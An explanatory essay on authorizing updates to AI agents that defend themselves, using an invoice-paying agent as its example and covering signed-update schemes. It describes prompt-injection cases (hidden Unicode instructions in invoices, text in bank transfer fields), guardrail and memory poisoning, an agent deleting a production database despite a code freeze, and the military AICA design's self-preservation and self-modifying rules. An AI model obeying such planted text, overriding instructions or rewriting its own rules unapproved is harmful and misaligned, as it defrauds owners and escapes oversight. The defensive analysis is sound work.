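# Who authorizes security updates to deployed AI agents that defend themselves

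## What changes when an AI agent that defends itself is updated?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act: its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Companies use agents to read mail, write code and move money. Attackers try to turn these agents against their owners, so many agents have defenses. After release, engineers retrain filters and rewrite rules, and some defenses revise themselves from experience without an engineer. An update is any lasting change to the defenses or another part of the agent. Authorizing an update means deciding, with the right to do so, that it may take effect. It is often unclear who holds that right, partly because an agent has many parts and different people can change different parts.

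### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent that reads the mailbox, matches each invoice to an order and schedules the payment. The company lets it pay up to $5,000 without asking, but wants a person to confirm any change to a supplier's bank account.

Attackers already use prompt injection against agents like this one, planting text in material the agent will read and wording it so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a fraud campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails carried invoices for around $88,000, impersonated the target company's founders or chief executive, and went mostly to financial controllers. They also contained hidden instructions in Unicode tag characters, which mail programs do not display but a language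 model may read as ordinary letters. The hidden text told any agent reading the mail to forward the email and its PDF to an accounts-payable address. That address was apparently in the target's own domain, so a rule against mailing outsiders would not have blocked the forwarding. When Sublime tested the message on several models, some never surfaced the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognized the attack.

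Attackers don't need to make their text invisible. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that a plain bill for a music service, with the attacker's request typed at the bottom, worked against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, in a test where more elaborate prompts often failed. In an example from *CoDeL* (2026), an altered rent notice keeps its genuine instruction to raise a standing order to €1,350. It also "corrects" one date and uses the correction to claim €50 of arrears, payable to the attacker. The text can also arrive by routes other than email. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) put their text in the description field of a €0.02 bank transfer, and the bank's assistant read it when the customer asked about recent transactions.

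*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses against such attacks into three families, and the invoice agent could use all of them. A filter removes incoming text that looks like a planted instruction; here it would delete the invisible characters before the model saw them. A prompt-level defense marks the email as outside data and reminds the model whose request it is serving. A system-level defense limits what the agent can do regardless of how the model interprets the email, for instance by holding any payment to an unfamiliar account until a person confirms it. *A2AS* (2025) proposes this last control for nearly the same case, where hidden text in an invoice replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's. A separate filter or rule that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or actions is called a guardrail.

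Cryptographic approval of the payment would not serve the same purpose. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, points out that signed payment orders protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning behind it. A deceived agent can produce a valid order for the wrong payee.

### Model and harness, defenses and values

The model is the trained network, whose learned numbers are its weights. The harness is everything around it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists the harness's jobs: running the loop of model calls, offering tools, assembling the text the model sees, keeping memory, shortening long histories, handing out work to other agents, and enforcing boundaries such as sandboxes and approvals. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces these to two functions, building the model's input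 and turning its output into actions. Most of the invoice agent's defenses are in the harness. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) holds that a user who authorizes an agent authorizes the model and harness together, because a new harness can change what the agent does while the model stays the same.

Anyone who has to approve a change can read an edit to instructions, memory or code and compare it with the previous version, as Wei and colleagues point out, but tracing a difference in behavior to new weights may take controlled experiments.

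One can also divide the agent's components by purpose. A defensive component, such as the mail filter, is meant to detect, block or recover from attacks. A value-bearing component, such as the weights or the instruction to pay only what the company owes, determines what the agent aims at and what it refuses. This division does not match the one between model and harness, and its two categories overlap. Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, so the weights also contain a defense. An instruction never to obey requests found in email is a security measure, but it also determines whom the agent serves.

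### The kinds of update

A change to the model's weights is the hardest kind of update to inspect. Usually the model's developer makes it through further training. A deploying organization can do the same if it holds the weights, or get a similar result by editing one line of a settings file so that the agent calls a different model. The effects are visible only in the agent's behavior, and they can be large when the agent handles payments. The *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) includes nine requests to pay again for data that the agent had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same family, paid all nine. A company that switched its invoice agent from one model to the other could see a similar change in behavior without having changed any rule or permission.

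A guardrail model is a separate network that sorts text or proposed actions into safe and unsafe. Its vendor or the company's security team retrains it, sometimes on examples from live traffic. Training on live traffic makes poisoning possible, in which an attacker feeds the model chosen data so that it learns what the attacker wants. Someone might send hundreds of harmless invoices containing a certain phrase until the filter treats the phrase as a sign that an invoice is safe. Retraining can affect both how many attacks the filter misses and how much legitimate work it blocks. In tests by Ma and colleagues, two filters built to catch injections cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed text the agents needed.

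Security analysts write most detection rules, which are fixed patterns to look for. Microsoft (2026) describes a rule that looks for the same invisible tag characters used in the October campaign. A naive version also flagged the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which are encoded with those characters, so analysts tuned it. On February 9, 2026, the rule's hits rose sharply. It was originally meant to find prompt injection, but it had found phishing emails whose senders used the characters to evade ordinary filters. Analysts can see the effects of a rule change in the number of alerts, but that number also depends on what attackers do. A drop after tuning may mean that there are fewer false alarms or that the rule now misses real attacks.

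Governing instructions are the standing text that sets the model's role and limits. The deploying organization writes most of this text, which adds to whatever behavior the developer has trained in. Anyone with access can compare the new text with the old, but how the model will act on it is less certain. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database after acknowledging an instruction not to touch it during a code freeze that nothing in the software enforced.

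The agent writes its own memory, often many times a day and without anyone's approval. Much of this is harmless record-keeping. Wei and colleagues do not count appended logs as a revision of the harness, but reusable procedures that the agent has learned can count. An entry such as "this supplier confirmed its new account, no need to ask again" is effectively a rule, and anyone who can email the agent may have helped to write it. In the memory attacks that Ruan and colleagues study, the attacker plants an entry in one session, and the damage occurs in a later one, when the agent retrieves the entry during an innocent task.

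New tools let the agent attempt more. The deploying organization usually adds them, but a tool's supplier can change what the tool does without changing its name, so the agent's reach may change even if its list of tools stays the same. Zhang and Zhang distinguish between competence, which is what the agent can infer or plan, affordance, which is what the harness makes it possible to try, and authority, which is what the surrounding system will permit. A payment tool gives the invoice agent an affordance, but the agent has authority only if the bank accepts its orders.

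Administrators or users write the permissions that set an agent's authority. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved payees, as close as possible to the wallet that holds the money. Joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access. A wider permission may have no visible effect for months, until an attack uses it, and a broken limit can also go unnoticed. *Bounded Loops* reports an enforcement fault in its authors' own system for limiting what agents spend, which occurred while everything an operator could inspect was correct. They had not thought to ask which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement, a question that would have revealed the fault.

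Signing keys are the least visible of these parts. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved the exact contents of an update, and update software can reject any update without a valid signature. Whoever runs the update system can usually replace the keys that the software trusts, which changes who can approve every later update. Tests of the agent's behavior will not show this replacement, because it doesn't affect how the agent does tasks such as handling invoices.

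### Proposing, testing, authorizing and installing

After the October campaign, the company might want its agent to strip tag characters from all incoming mail. An analyst proposes the new rule, or a language model drafts a proposal from the record of a failed run. Colleagues test the rule against old mail and known attacks, and the head of security authorizes it. Update software then installs it on the machines where the agent runs.

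Wei and colleagues distinguish four acts, even for harnesses that revise themselves: a system proposes a candidate, assesses it and admits it, and a further step promotes it into the program that later tasks use. A candidate can sit in an archive without running anywhere. Admission may or may not require a person's approval. With memory, all four acts can happen at once, because a line takes effect as soon as the agent writes it.

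Even a flawless test result doesn't settle who has the right to act on it, though passing a test is easily confused with having permission. A regression test checks that the new version still does correctly what earlier versions did, such as paying a supplier whose emails end with a Welsh flag. The evidence from such a test is often weaker than it looks. Wei and colleagues give a formula for how far a measured gain may overstate the real one. By that formula, an updater that compares five candidates per round over twenty rounds needs about 6,100 fresh test tasks in every round before a measured gain of five percentage points counts as a real improvement, with 95% confidence across all the comparisons. The bound is conservative, and a real system might manage with fewer. But it holds only for tasks that had no part in shaping the candidates, and two published systems that Wei and colleagues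 discuss reuse tasks during the search.

### Who could authorize an update

The model's developer is one candidate to authorize updates. It knows the weights better than anyone but knows little about the deploying company's suppliers. The deploying company knows its suppliers and bears the loss when $88,000 goes to the wrong account, but it often cannot inspect the model or a vendor's filter.

Users could decide for themselves, as many products already ask them to, but the evidence on how well they do it is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some had a model review each action, and some set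 standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". The standing rules let the most overreach through. Yan tested approval of actions, which are easier to judge than updates because an ordinary user can check a payment's amount and payee but can see almost nothing of what changed in a retrained filter.

An outside body, such as a regulator, auditor or independent laboratory, has no stake in a quick release, but it would struggle to keep up with rules that change every week.

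The remaining candidate is the agent itself, or another agent acting for it. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* advertises an "Autonomous Detection Engineer", a program that uses an automated analyst's findings to close gaps in detection. An agent can propose and test updates this way, but it is less clear whether it should also authorize them, because an attacker who had deceived the agent could then influence the decision. Zhang and Zhang accept an agent's record as a reason to let it use more of the authority it has already been granted, but never as a reason to raise the limit of that authority.

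### Too fixed and too free

Attackers adapt, so a company can't let its most cautious employee take unlimited time to review every update. Ma and colleagues tested fixed defenses by having a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds, given only whether earlier attempts had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter, had stopped every attack in the standard set, but it let through 28% of the rewritten attacks when it guarded GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model by now, and 4.6% when it guarded Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some system-level defenses held up much better, because a limit on what the agent may do does not depend on how the attacker words the request. Filters and rules therefore seem to need frequent revision. Ruan and colleagues report that defenses revised by a language model based on failed runs mostly did better than handcrafted ones.

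The opposite danger is drift, in which a system's behavior moves away from what someone approved through changes that may each look acceptable. Wei and colleagues use addition to put an upper bound on one form of drift. If each update may lose up to half a percentage point on older tasks, twenty updates may lose up to ten points, even though each passed its check. In the invoice agent, the changes might be a filter that becomes less strict after complaints about blocked suppliers, a memory entry that treats one confirmed account as a precedent, and a tuned rule that no longer flags a changed account number. After these three updates, the agent may no longer ask before paying into a new account, as the version the company approved did.

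## Why let a defense change before a person has approved it?

A person who reviewed every change to the invoice agent might notice it drifting, but attackers can keep using a weakness while the fix waits for approval. Sometimes the system cannot reach a reviewer at all. Military researchers use these two problems to argue in detail for autonomy, in a design for software that defends a vehicle's computers without human help.

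### A defender that works alone

Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group with scientists from 11 countries designed the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. "Agent" here means any program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and the design does not depend on a language model. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2018) assumes that malware has already entered one or more computers on a drone, ship or other vehicle, and that the enemy is jamming the radio or the vehicle is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. Specialists at a distant center therefore cannot see what is happening, and any crew on board has neither the skills nor the time to hunt for malware.

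Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, lists the agent's five functions:

- Sensing and world state identification: the agent collects data from its host and from itself, and compares them with patterns that signal trouble.
- Planning and action selection: it draws up possible responses and picks one that fits its goals and limits.
- Collaboration and negotiation: it exchanges information with other agents or a command center and agrees on a joint response.
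- Action execution: it carries out the plan, checks whether each step worked and adjusts.
- Learning and knowledge improvement: it uses the results to revise what it knows.

Kott and colleagues illustrate the design with a parked vehicle that picks up malware from infected maintenance equipment. The malware starts scanning the vehicle's network, and an AICA on the control computer detects the scan and alerts the agents on neighboring systems. When the malware alters a configuration file outside any maintenance period, the agent on the communications system orders that system to require elevated privileges for configuration changes. The malware can go no further, the agents isolate their systems, and a maintenance team finds it. The agent's order changes who can authorize updates to the machine it protects, and the agent gives it without a person's approval. But the change makes the system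 stricter, so a mistake would block legitimate work rather than let an intruder in.

Malware that detects the agent will try to destroy it, so Kott makes self-preservation one of the agent's key responsibilities. The agent hides, disguises its activity and may avoid contacting friendly agents when a message would reveal it. But it must not deceive its human operators, and in exceptional cases safety may require it to enter a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself.

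Rules of engagement, the military term for standing orders on the use of force, govern destructive actions such as deleting or quarantining software. The agent may take such actions only on the computer where it resides. It may copy itself to another computer only under exceptional, specified conditions, and only within a friendly network. Within those limits, the agent weighs risks and benefits itself. When it has no time to do so, it follows simple rules that pair a condition with an action.

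Kott argues for this much independence partly because sophisticated malware may degrade or fake the link between the agent and its supervisors early in an attack. If the malware cuts the link, a defense that needs remote approval stops working during the attack. If it fakes the link, supervisors may see a healthy vehicle, and the agent may receive orders from the enemy. Cryptographic signatures can expose a forged order, but they can't restore a cut link. Kott adds that there are too few human experts for the growing number of systems, and that some attacks, such as hijacking a car at high speed, require a response within seconds.

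The argument about communications applies much better to a jammed drone than to an invoice agent. A company can normally reach its own servers, so the nearest equivalent to a jammed radio is an approver who is unavailable, such as a head of security who is asleep. Letting an agent rewrite its own rules whenever it loses contact also gives attackers a reason to cut the link, because they can then feed the agent misleading experience while nobody is watching.

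### Acting alone and changing alone

A defense can act without approval and still be unable to change its own rules. Kott and colleagues describe three arrangements for learning. In the most restricted, the agent learns nothing during a mission and relies on databases its operators loaded beforehand. In the next, it gathers and reports information about attacks, but its behavior stays the same. In the most permissive, it learns in real time, and its goals and policies change as the environment does. Even the most restricted agent could isolate an infected computer without approval. Losing contact with operators is therefore a good reason to let a defense act on its own, but a weaker reason to let it change its rules.

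The case for change during a mission also assumes that the enemy's methods will change before the agent is back in contact. Kott and colleagues expect malware to evolve rapidly, and they require the agent to learn both offline and in operation, as some other intrusion response systems do. Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, go further and argue that agents must be able to adapt their own code, algorithms or rules, because their contact with each other and with human operators will sometimes be unstable. They also listed this ability among the unsolved research problems and estimated that AICA was at least 10 to 15 years from daily military use.

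AICA's designers, Kott and colleagues, warn that one of its actions might "break" the friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data. In their view, a military user has to weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. Kott makes the same argument for users in general, and admits that the argument is "not fully comforting".

Kott expects that a human supervisor who could step in at any moment would do more harm than good. He compares the supervisor to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears. The passenger is out of practice and probably less alert than the car's software. In cyber-defense a person is at an even greater disadvantage, because events are too brief and the data too plentiful for a person to keep up. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the agent is already good at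 its job, and Kott supports it with an analogy rather than an experiment. The prototype he describes responded to an indicated attack with a defensive action, which is a small part of the full design.

Kott instead lets the supervisor watch how the agent behaves and then change its goals, decision criteria and constraints, or give it more examples to learn from, while it keeps running. Kott and colleagues likewise require that a remote controller be able to direct the agent and update its software whenever communications allow. The agent can therefore decide quickly, within limits that a person adjusts more slowly. The most permissive learning arrangement ends this division of control, because it lets the agent's own goals change in the field. The research problems that Kott and colleagues leave open include when to overrule an agent's goals, how to detect deviations from them, and whether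 engineers can validate what an agent has learned.

Control must also pass between the agent and the remote center, which has better tools and more expertise and whose help the agent needs if malware defeats it. Kott calls for a clear protocol for handing responsibility to the center and back, and for rules that keep the two from interfering with each other when both are active, but his overview specifies neither. This gap matters most when an agent has been learning while disconnected, because it reconnects as a version nobody has approved. Someone then has to decide whether to keep what it learned, discard it, or reconcile it with updates the center issued in the meantime.

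### How soon attackers use new weaknesses

Attackers are fast, at least with the weaknesses they choose to exploit. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. It estimates that the mean time to exploit a software flaw in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning attacks began on average a week before a patch existed. In 2018 the figure was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

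Attackers also move faster once they are inside a network. Criminals who break in often pass their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, as the first group more often installed the second group's tools during the break-in. Nobody can review a new rule in 22 seconds, though an existing rule that isolates the machine could run in that time.

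Other companies measure the interval from the day a flaw becomes public. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and 22% more within a month. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that the interval averaged three days for high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026, based on data from the security company Rapid7.

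*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, gives a much longer interval than Rapid7, with a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. Attackers exploited about 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% the year before. The two companies' intervals probably differ because they count different flaws. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, while VulnCheck included all 495 added to its list in the half-year, some of which attackers may have first exploited long after publication.

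All these figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. VulnCheck added about 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 newly published. Around 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, about as many as in earlier periods, although the number published had grown sharply.

AI may shorten the interval further, because a patch shows attackers where the weakness was. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company suspects attackers of using language models to compare software versions and turn published fixes into attacks. In one case from February 2026, a group was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined within seven. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google described a system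 in November that turned fixes into attacks with no human involved. Otto (2026) notes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. Even so, while a company reviews a published patch, it is running software whose weakness the patch has helped reveal.

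The software around a language model has such flaws too. Garrity counts 28 exploited flaws in AI products during the half-year. In attacks on Langflow, a tool for building agents, intruders stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining programs and tried to reach other machines. The figures are a less reliable guide to prompt injection, because a newly worded malicious invoice usually gets no catalogue entry or publication date.

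For most updates, these figures support a fast review rather than none. Garrity cites a CISA directive that recommends patching within as little as three days when there is evidence of exploitation or the flaw is especially dangerous. That leaves time for a reviewer who needs 12 hours. The case for skipping review is strongest when attacks have already begun and the company can estimate the harm from each hour of delay.

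### When waiting costs more than acting

Kott's advice to balance the harm an agent may do against the losses from inaction can become a rough calculation. Suppose a company has an update ready and must choose between installing it now and waiting for a reviewer. Skipping the review pays if

λ·D·ΔT > p·F

On the left, λ is the number of successful attacks per hour that the update would prevent, D is the loss from each attack, and ΔT is the hours saved. Self-updating guardrails, like the one from the security company Sangfor, are also meant to save these hours. On the right, p is the chance that the update contains a fault that review would have caught, and F is the loss that fault would cause. Faults that the reviewer would have missed do not count, because the company would suffer them with or without review.

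In a hypothetical example, a company runs invoice agents for many customers, and at 8 p.m. attackers start to get past the mail filter. An improved filter is ready, but the person who must approve it will not finish reviewing it until 8 a.m. If 0.5 attacks succeed per hour (λ) and each causes $2,000 in damage (D), six attacks succeed during the 12-hour wait (ΔT), and installing the filter at once would save $12,000. But if installing it before the review ends carries a 2% chance (p) of an uncaught fault that costs $1,000,000 (F), the expected cost of that fault is $20,000, so waiting is better by $8,000.

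This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Skipping review would be cheaper if the review took more than 20 hours, if more than 0.83 attacks succeeded per hour, or if p were below 1.2%. Few companies could estimate p that precisely. p may also be higher than usual during an attack, when a filter that learns from live traffic is most exposed to poisoning. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost a million dollars should not treat a 2% chance of that loss as equivalent to a $20,000 bill.

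Shortening the review may be better than skipping it. If an on-call reviewer could approve the filter in two hours, skipping review would save only $2,000, and its expected cost would still be $20,000.

### One hour on 5% of systems

The company could also use a staged rollout, in which it installs an update on a small share of systems and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose it puts the new filter on 5% of systems for one hour and then on all of them for the remaining 11. The first hour saves $50 and the rest of the night saves $11,000, for a total of $11,050. If any fault shows itself within that hour, the company withdraws the update and only 5% of systems suffer. The expected cost of a fault falls from $20,000 to $1,000, and acting is now better by about $10,000. (Withdrawing a faulty update also gives up the rest of the night's protection, but that lowers the average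 saving by only about $220.)

The advantage depends on the fault appearing within the hour. A crash probably would, since the affected agents would stop processing invoices, but a slow shift in behavior would not. If the new filter no longer flagged changed account numbers, for example, it would still seem to work during the trial hour, perhaps better than the old one, because it would block fewer genuine suppliers. The company would then install it everywhere and face $20,000 in expected cost to save $11,050, so waiting would have been better. The staged release pays only when nearly half or more of the possible faults would show up within the hour.

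The trial also provides little evidence about whether the filter stops attacks. If all systems together have 0.5 successful attacks per hour, the 5% in the trial would average 0.025 per hour. Even with the old filter, the trial group would have no successful attacks in about 39 of 40 hours.

A longer trial would catch more faults but save less time. A six-hour trial on 5% of systems cuts the night's saving to $6,300. A trial lasting all 12 hours cuts it to $600, which is less than the $1,000 at risk even if the trial exposes every fault. The $1,000 figure assumes that harm grows with the number of systems affected. If one faulty agent leaked a password that all the agents share, a 5% trial could do as much harm as a full release.

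The company could limit the damage from slow faults by finishing the review while the new filter runs and rolling back to the old version if the reviewer objects. A slow fault would then last one night instead of months, though the company might not recover payments already sent to the wrong account.

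## What does a signed update prove, and how have approved updates gone wrong?

A reviewer's decision to install or withdraw a filter matters only if the computers running the agent carry it out and reject changes from anyone else. An attacker who can get those computers to accept a different filter doesn't need to get past the real one. Update systems use signatures to prevent this. The designs that protect ordinary software also work for an agent's rules, instructions and weights, because these are all files, but they work less well for an agent that keeps changing itself.

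### Signing and checking one file

Suppose the head of security approves a new mail filter. A signing program runs the filter's file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The program then combines the hash with the approver's private key, a secret number, to produce the signature.

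Each computer that runs the agent holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. When the filter arrives, the updater recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. If an attacker altered the file on the way or signed it with another key, the check fails and the computer keeps its old filter.

Checking the signature stops a forged file, but last year's filter still has a valid signature, so an attacker can resend that filter to bring back an old weakness. An attacker who copies the private key can approve any update.

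### Four roles and an expiry date

Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. Their findings led to The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that developers began in late 2009. TUF divides the power to approve updates among several roles. Each role has its own keys and a signing threshold, the minimum number of its keys that must sign the role's file before a computer accepts it.

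- Root: this file lists the keys and threshold of every role, including root itself. Computers get their first copy along with the updater, and the key holders keep the root keys offline.
- Targets: this file lists the size and hash of each update that computers may install. The role can delegate part of its authority, so a security team might sign mail filters but not payment limits.
- Snapshot: this file lists the current version number of every targets file.
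- Timestamp: this file gives the version and hash of the current snapshot file. An automated process signs it again at short intervals with a key that stays online.

The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains why the timestamp and snapshot files are separate. Computers download the timestamp file very often, so it should be small. The key that signs it is kept online and is the easiest to steal, and separating the files lets the snapshot key stay offline.

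Each file has a version number and an expiry date. The updater first updates its root file, then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order, and finally downloads the update. If a signature, version number, hash or date is wrong, it stops and reports the problem.

In a rollback attack, someone sends the invoice agent's computers a filter from before the company started stripping invisible characters. The signatures are genuine, but the version number in the accompanying file is lower than one the updater has already received, so the updater rejects the filter. The same rule applies when the company withdraws a faulty filter, so it signs a new targets file that lists the old filter again but has a higher version number.

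An attacker who controls the network can also mount a freeze attack, resending today's files to hide a new filter from the computers. The expiry date limits how long this can go unnoticed. If the timestamp file is valid for one day, the updater will raise an alarm within a day, but it still won't have the new filter. A vehicle keeping radio silence, like those in the AICA design, would raise the same alarm with no attacker involved.

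The snapshot file prevents an attacker from mixing versions. Suppose a new filter marks suspicious invoices in a format that only the new payment rules can process. If an attacker delivered the new filter with the old payment rules, the marks would have no effect, even though both files are genuine. The updater can reject this combination because the snapshot file lists which versions belong together.

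An attacker who briefly controls the signing server might instead set a version number so high that every later genuine update looks like a rollback. In TUF, the root role fixes this by replacing the timestamp and snapshot keys. Updaters then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files and start afresh.

### Stealing one, two and three of five keys

Suppose the company gives root keys to its head of security, its finance director, two engineers and an outside auditor, and requires three signatures.

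A thief who copies the auditor's key can produce one valid signature, but three are required. The other holders then sign a new root file that replaces the auditor's key. TUF requires this file to meet the signature thresholds of both the old and new lists of keys, so that computers can verify the change using keys they already trust. Three holders whose keys are on both lists can meet both thresholds. A computer that has been off for a year downloads all the root files it missed and checks each against the one before.

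With two keys, the thief still needs a third, and the company can recover in the same way, but all three of the other holders have to sign. If the finance director is on a long flight, the company can't recover until the plane lands, and the thief can use that time to look for a third key.

The thief can use three keys to sign a root file that names the thief's own keys for every role. Any computer that receives this file will accept it, install whatever the thief signs next, and reject the company's real updates. The Update Framework advises owners to assume that attackers have then taken over the affected machines, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". Somebody has to deliver new root keys by another route, perhaps by visiting each machine.

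A threshold of m out of n keys withstands the theft of m − 1 keys and the loss of n − m. A three-of-five threshold withstands two thefts or two losses. A four-of-five threshold withstands three thefts but only one loss, because if two holders lose their keys, nobody can approve an update.

Requiring signatures from several keys can make updates much safer. If each key had an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, a company with a single key would have a 1 in 20 chance of losing control. If the company required three of five keys, the chance would be about 0.12%, or 1 in 860. The risk is higher when the thefts are not independent. If one administrator manages all five holders' laptops, for example, a single break-in could expose every key. Five holders who rely on the same test report will also probably sign the same faulty filter.

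### Two repositories for one car

Offline keys are safe but slow to use, which is a problem when different machines need different software at different times. Carmakers have this problem because a car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that differ in memory, power and importance.

Uptane, an adaptation of TUF for vehicles, divides authority between two repositories. The image repository holds the approved programs for every unit, and the carmaker signs its contents with offline keys. The director repository selects which of those programs a particular car should install now, and signs its orders automatically with online keys. The car sends the director a signed list of its installed software, receives an order, and checks that the hashes and sizes in the order match those in the image repository.

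The Uptane standard assumes that an attacker may take over either the director repository or the image repository, but not both. An attacker who controls the director can choose among programs the carmaker approved with its offline keys, and might pick a combination that works badly together, but cannot introduce a new program. Control of the image repository alone does not let an attacker order any car to install anything.

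This protection depends on each unit checking both repositories. Uptane allows weaker units to check only the director's signature, and the Uptane deployment guide warns that whoever holds the director's targets key could make those units install malware.

A company could divide authority over its invoice agents in the same way. Reviewers would approve a library of filters during working hours and sign it with offline keys, and an automated director would choose among them at any hour. If attacks began at 8 p.m., the director could switch every agent to a stricter filter approved in March, but it could not install one written that evening. The company could therefore respond quickly without an unreviewed update, provided the library already contained a filter suited to the attack.

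### Public logs and signed models

Thresholds make keys harder to misuse, but if misuse still happens, a transparency log makes it easier to discover. The log is a public record of signatures, designed so that nobody can remove or alter an entry without being detected. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how an open-source signing service uses one for AI models. A developer or an automated training job proves its identity with a login token. The service issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and the signature and certificate go into the log. Anyone can verify the model later, even after the certificate has expired.

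If an employee secretly signs a doctored model in the company's name, the log will contain an entry the company did not expect. But someone has to be watching for it, and customers may install the model before anyone reacts.

A model usually consists of several files, and an attacker could leave the weights alone and change another file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all of them with one signature. The signer lists the hash of each file, including the weights, the configuration, any datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The signature covers the whole list, so genuine weights with an altered tokenizer would fail the check.

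The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wants developers to sign claims about their models as well. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process and these inputs produced it) and other properties, such as a test score. The buyer decides whose claims to trust, and can stop trusting a developer whose claim turns out to be false. CoSAI also recommends signing a model both after training and at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Buyers should check the signature as late as possible, ideally just before loading the model into memory.

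These schemes protect files. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that Sigstore's signatures don't cover a model's outputs. This matters to any company that uses a model over the internet instead of running it, because the company never receives the weights. It therefore can't hash them and has to rely on the provider to say which model read its invoices.

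### Hashing the whole agent

An updater checks files as they arrive, but an agent can change later, for example by adding a tool, while its passwords and payment credentials keep working. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses binding the credentials to the agent's current configuration: a hash of its instructions, its model's identifier, a hash of its tool list and the state of its memory. Any change would invalidate the credentials until someone reauthorized the agent. The paper compares this to measured boot, in which a computer records a hash of each piece of software during startup.

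Zhou (2026) works out a version in detail in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. The agent's certificate contains a hash computed from the name, version, code and permissions of every tool. Before granting access, a verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools. If an agent certified to write and test code has since added a web browser from a plugin marketplace, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses access. Verification takes about 97 microseconds, so speed is not an obstacle. The scheme is weaker for closed-source tools, because the hash covers only their public name, version and interface and would miss a change to the underlying code.

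The certificate also names the model, but a name doesn't prove that the provider is running that model. Zhou suggests replaying recorded requests and comparing the answers, which works because many models give nearly the same answer to the same input. If n replays all match, then at significance level α the share of answers that would differ is at most

1 − α^(1/n)

For 100 replays and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), this bound is about 3%. That would reassure someone worried about a cheap substitute model that differs often. It offers less protection against a deliberate attack, because a substituted model that misbehaved on one invoice in 1,000 would pass 100 random checks about 90% of the time. The method also suits some models better than others, as consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 among the nine that Zhou tested.

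*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests a simpler check in a simulation. Before the agent runs, the system compares the agent's model, its tools and a hash of its instructions with the approved values, and rejects any mismatch. The check happens once, when a request enters the system, so it could miss a change the agent makes during the task.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies TUF's rollback defense to skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads as needed. Each new version of a signed skill has a higher version number, and the harness rejects an older copy once it has seen a newer one.

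Surapani and colleagues propose including memory in the configuration, while Zhou deliberately leaves it out. Both choices cause problems for an agent that learns.

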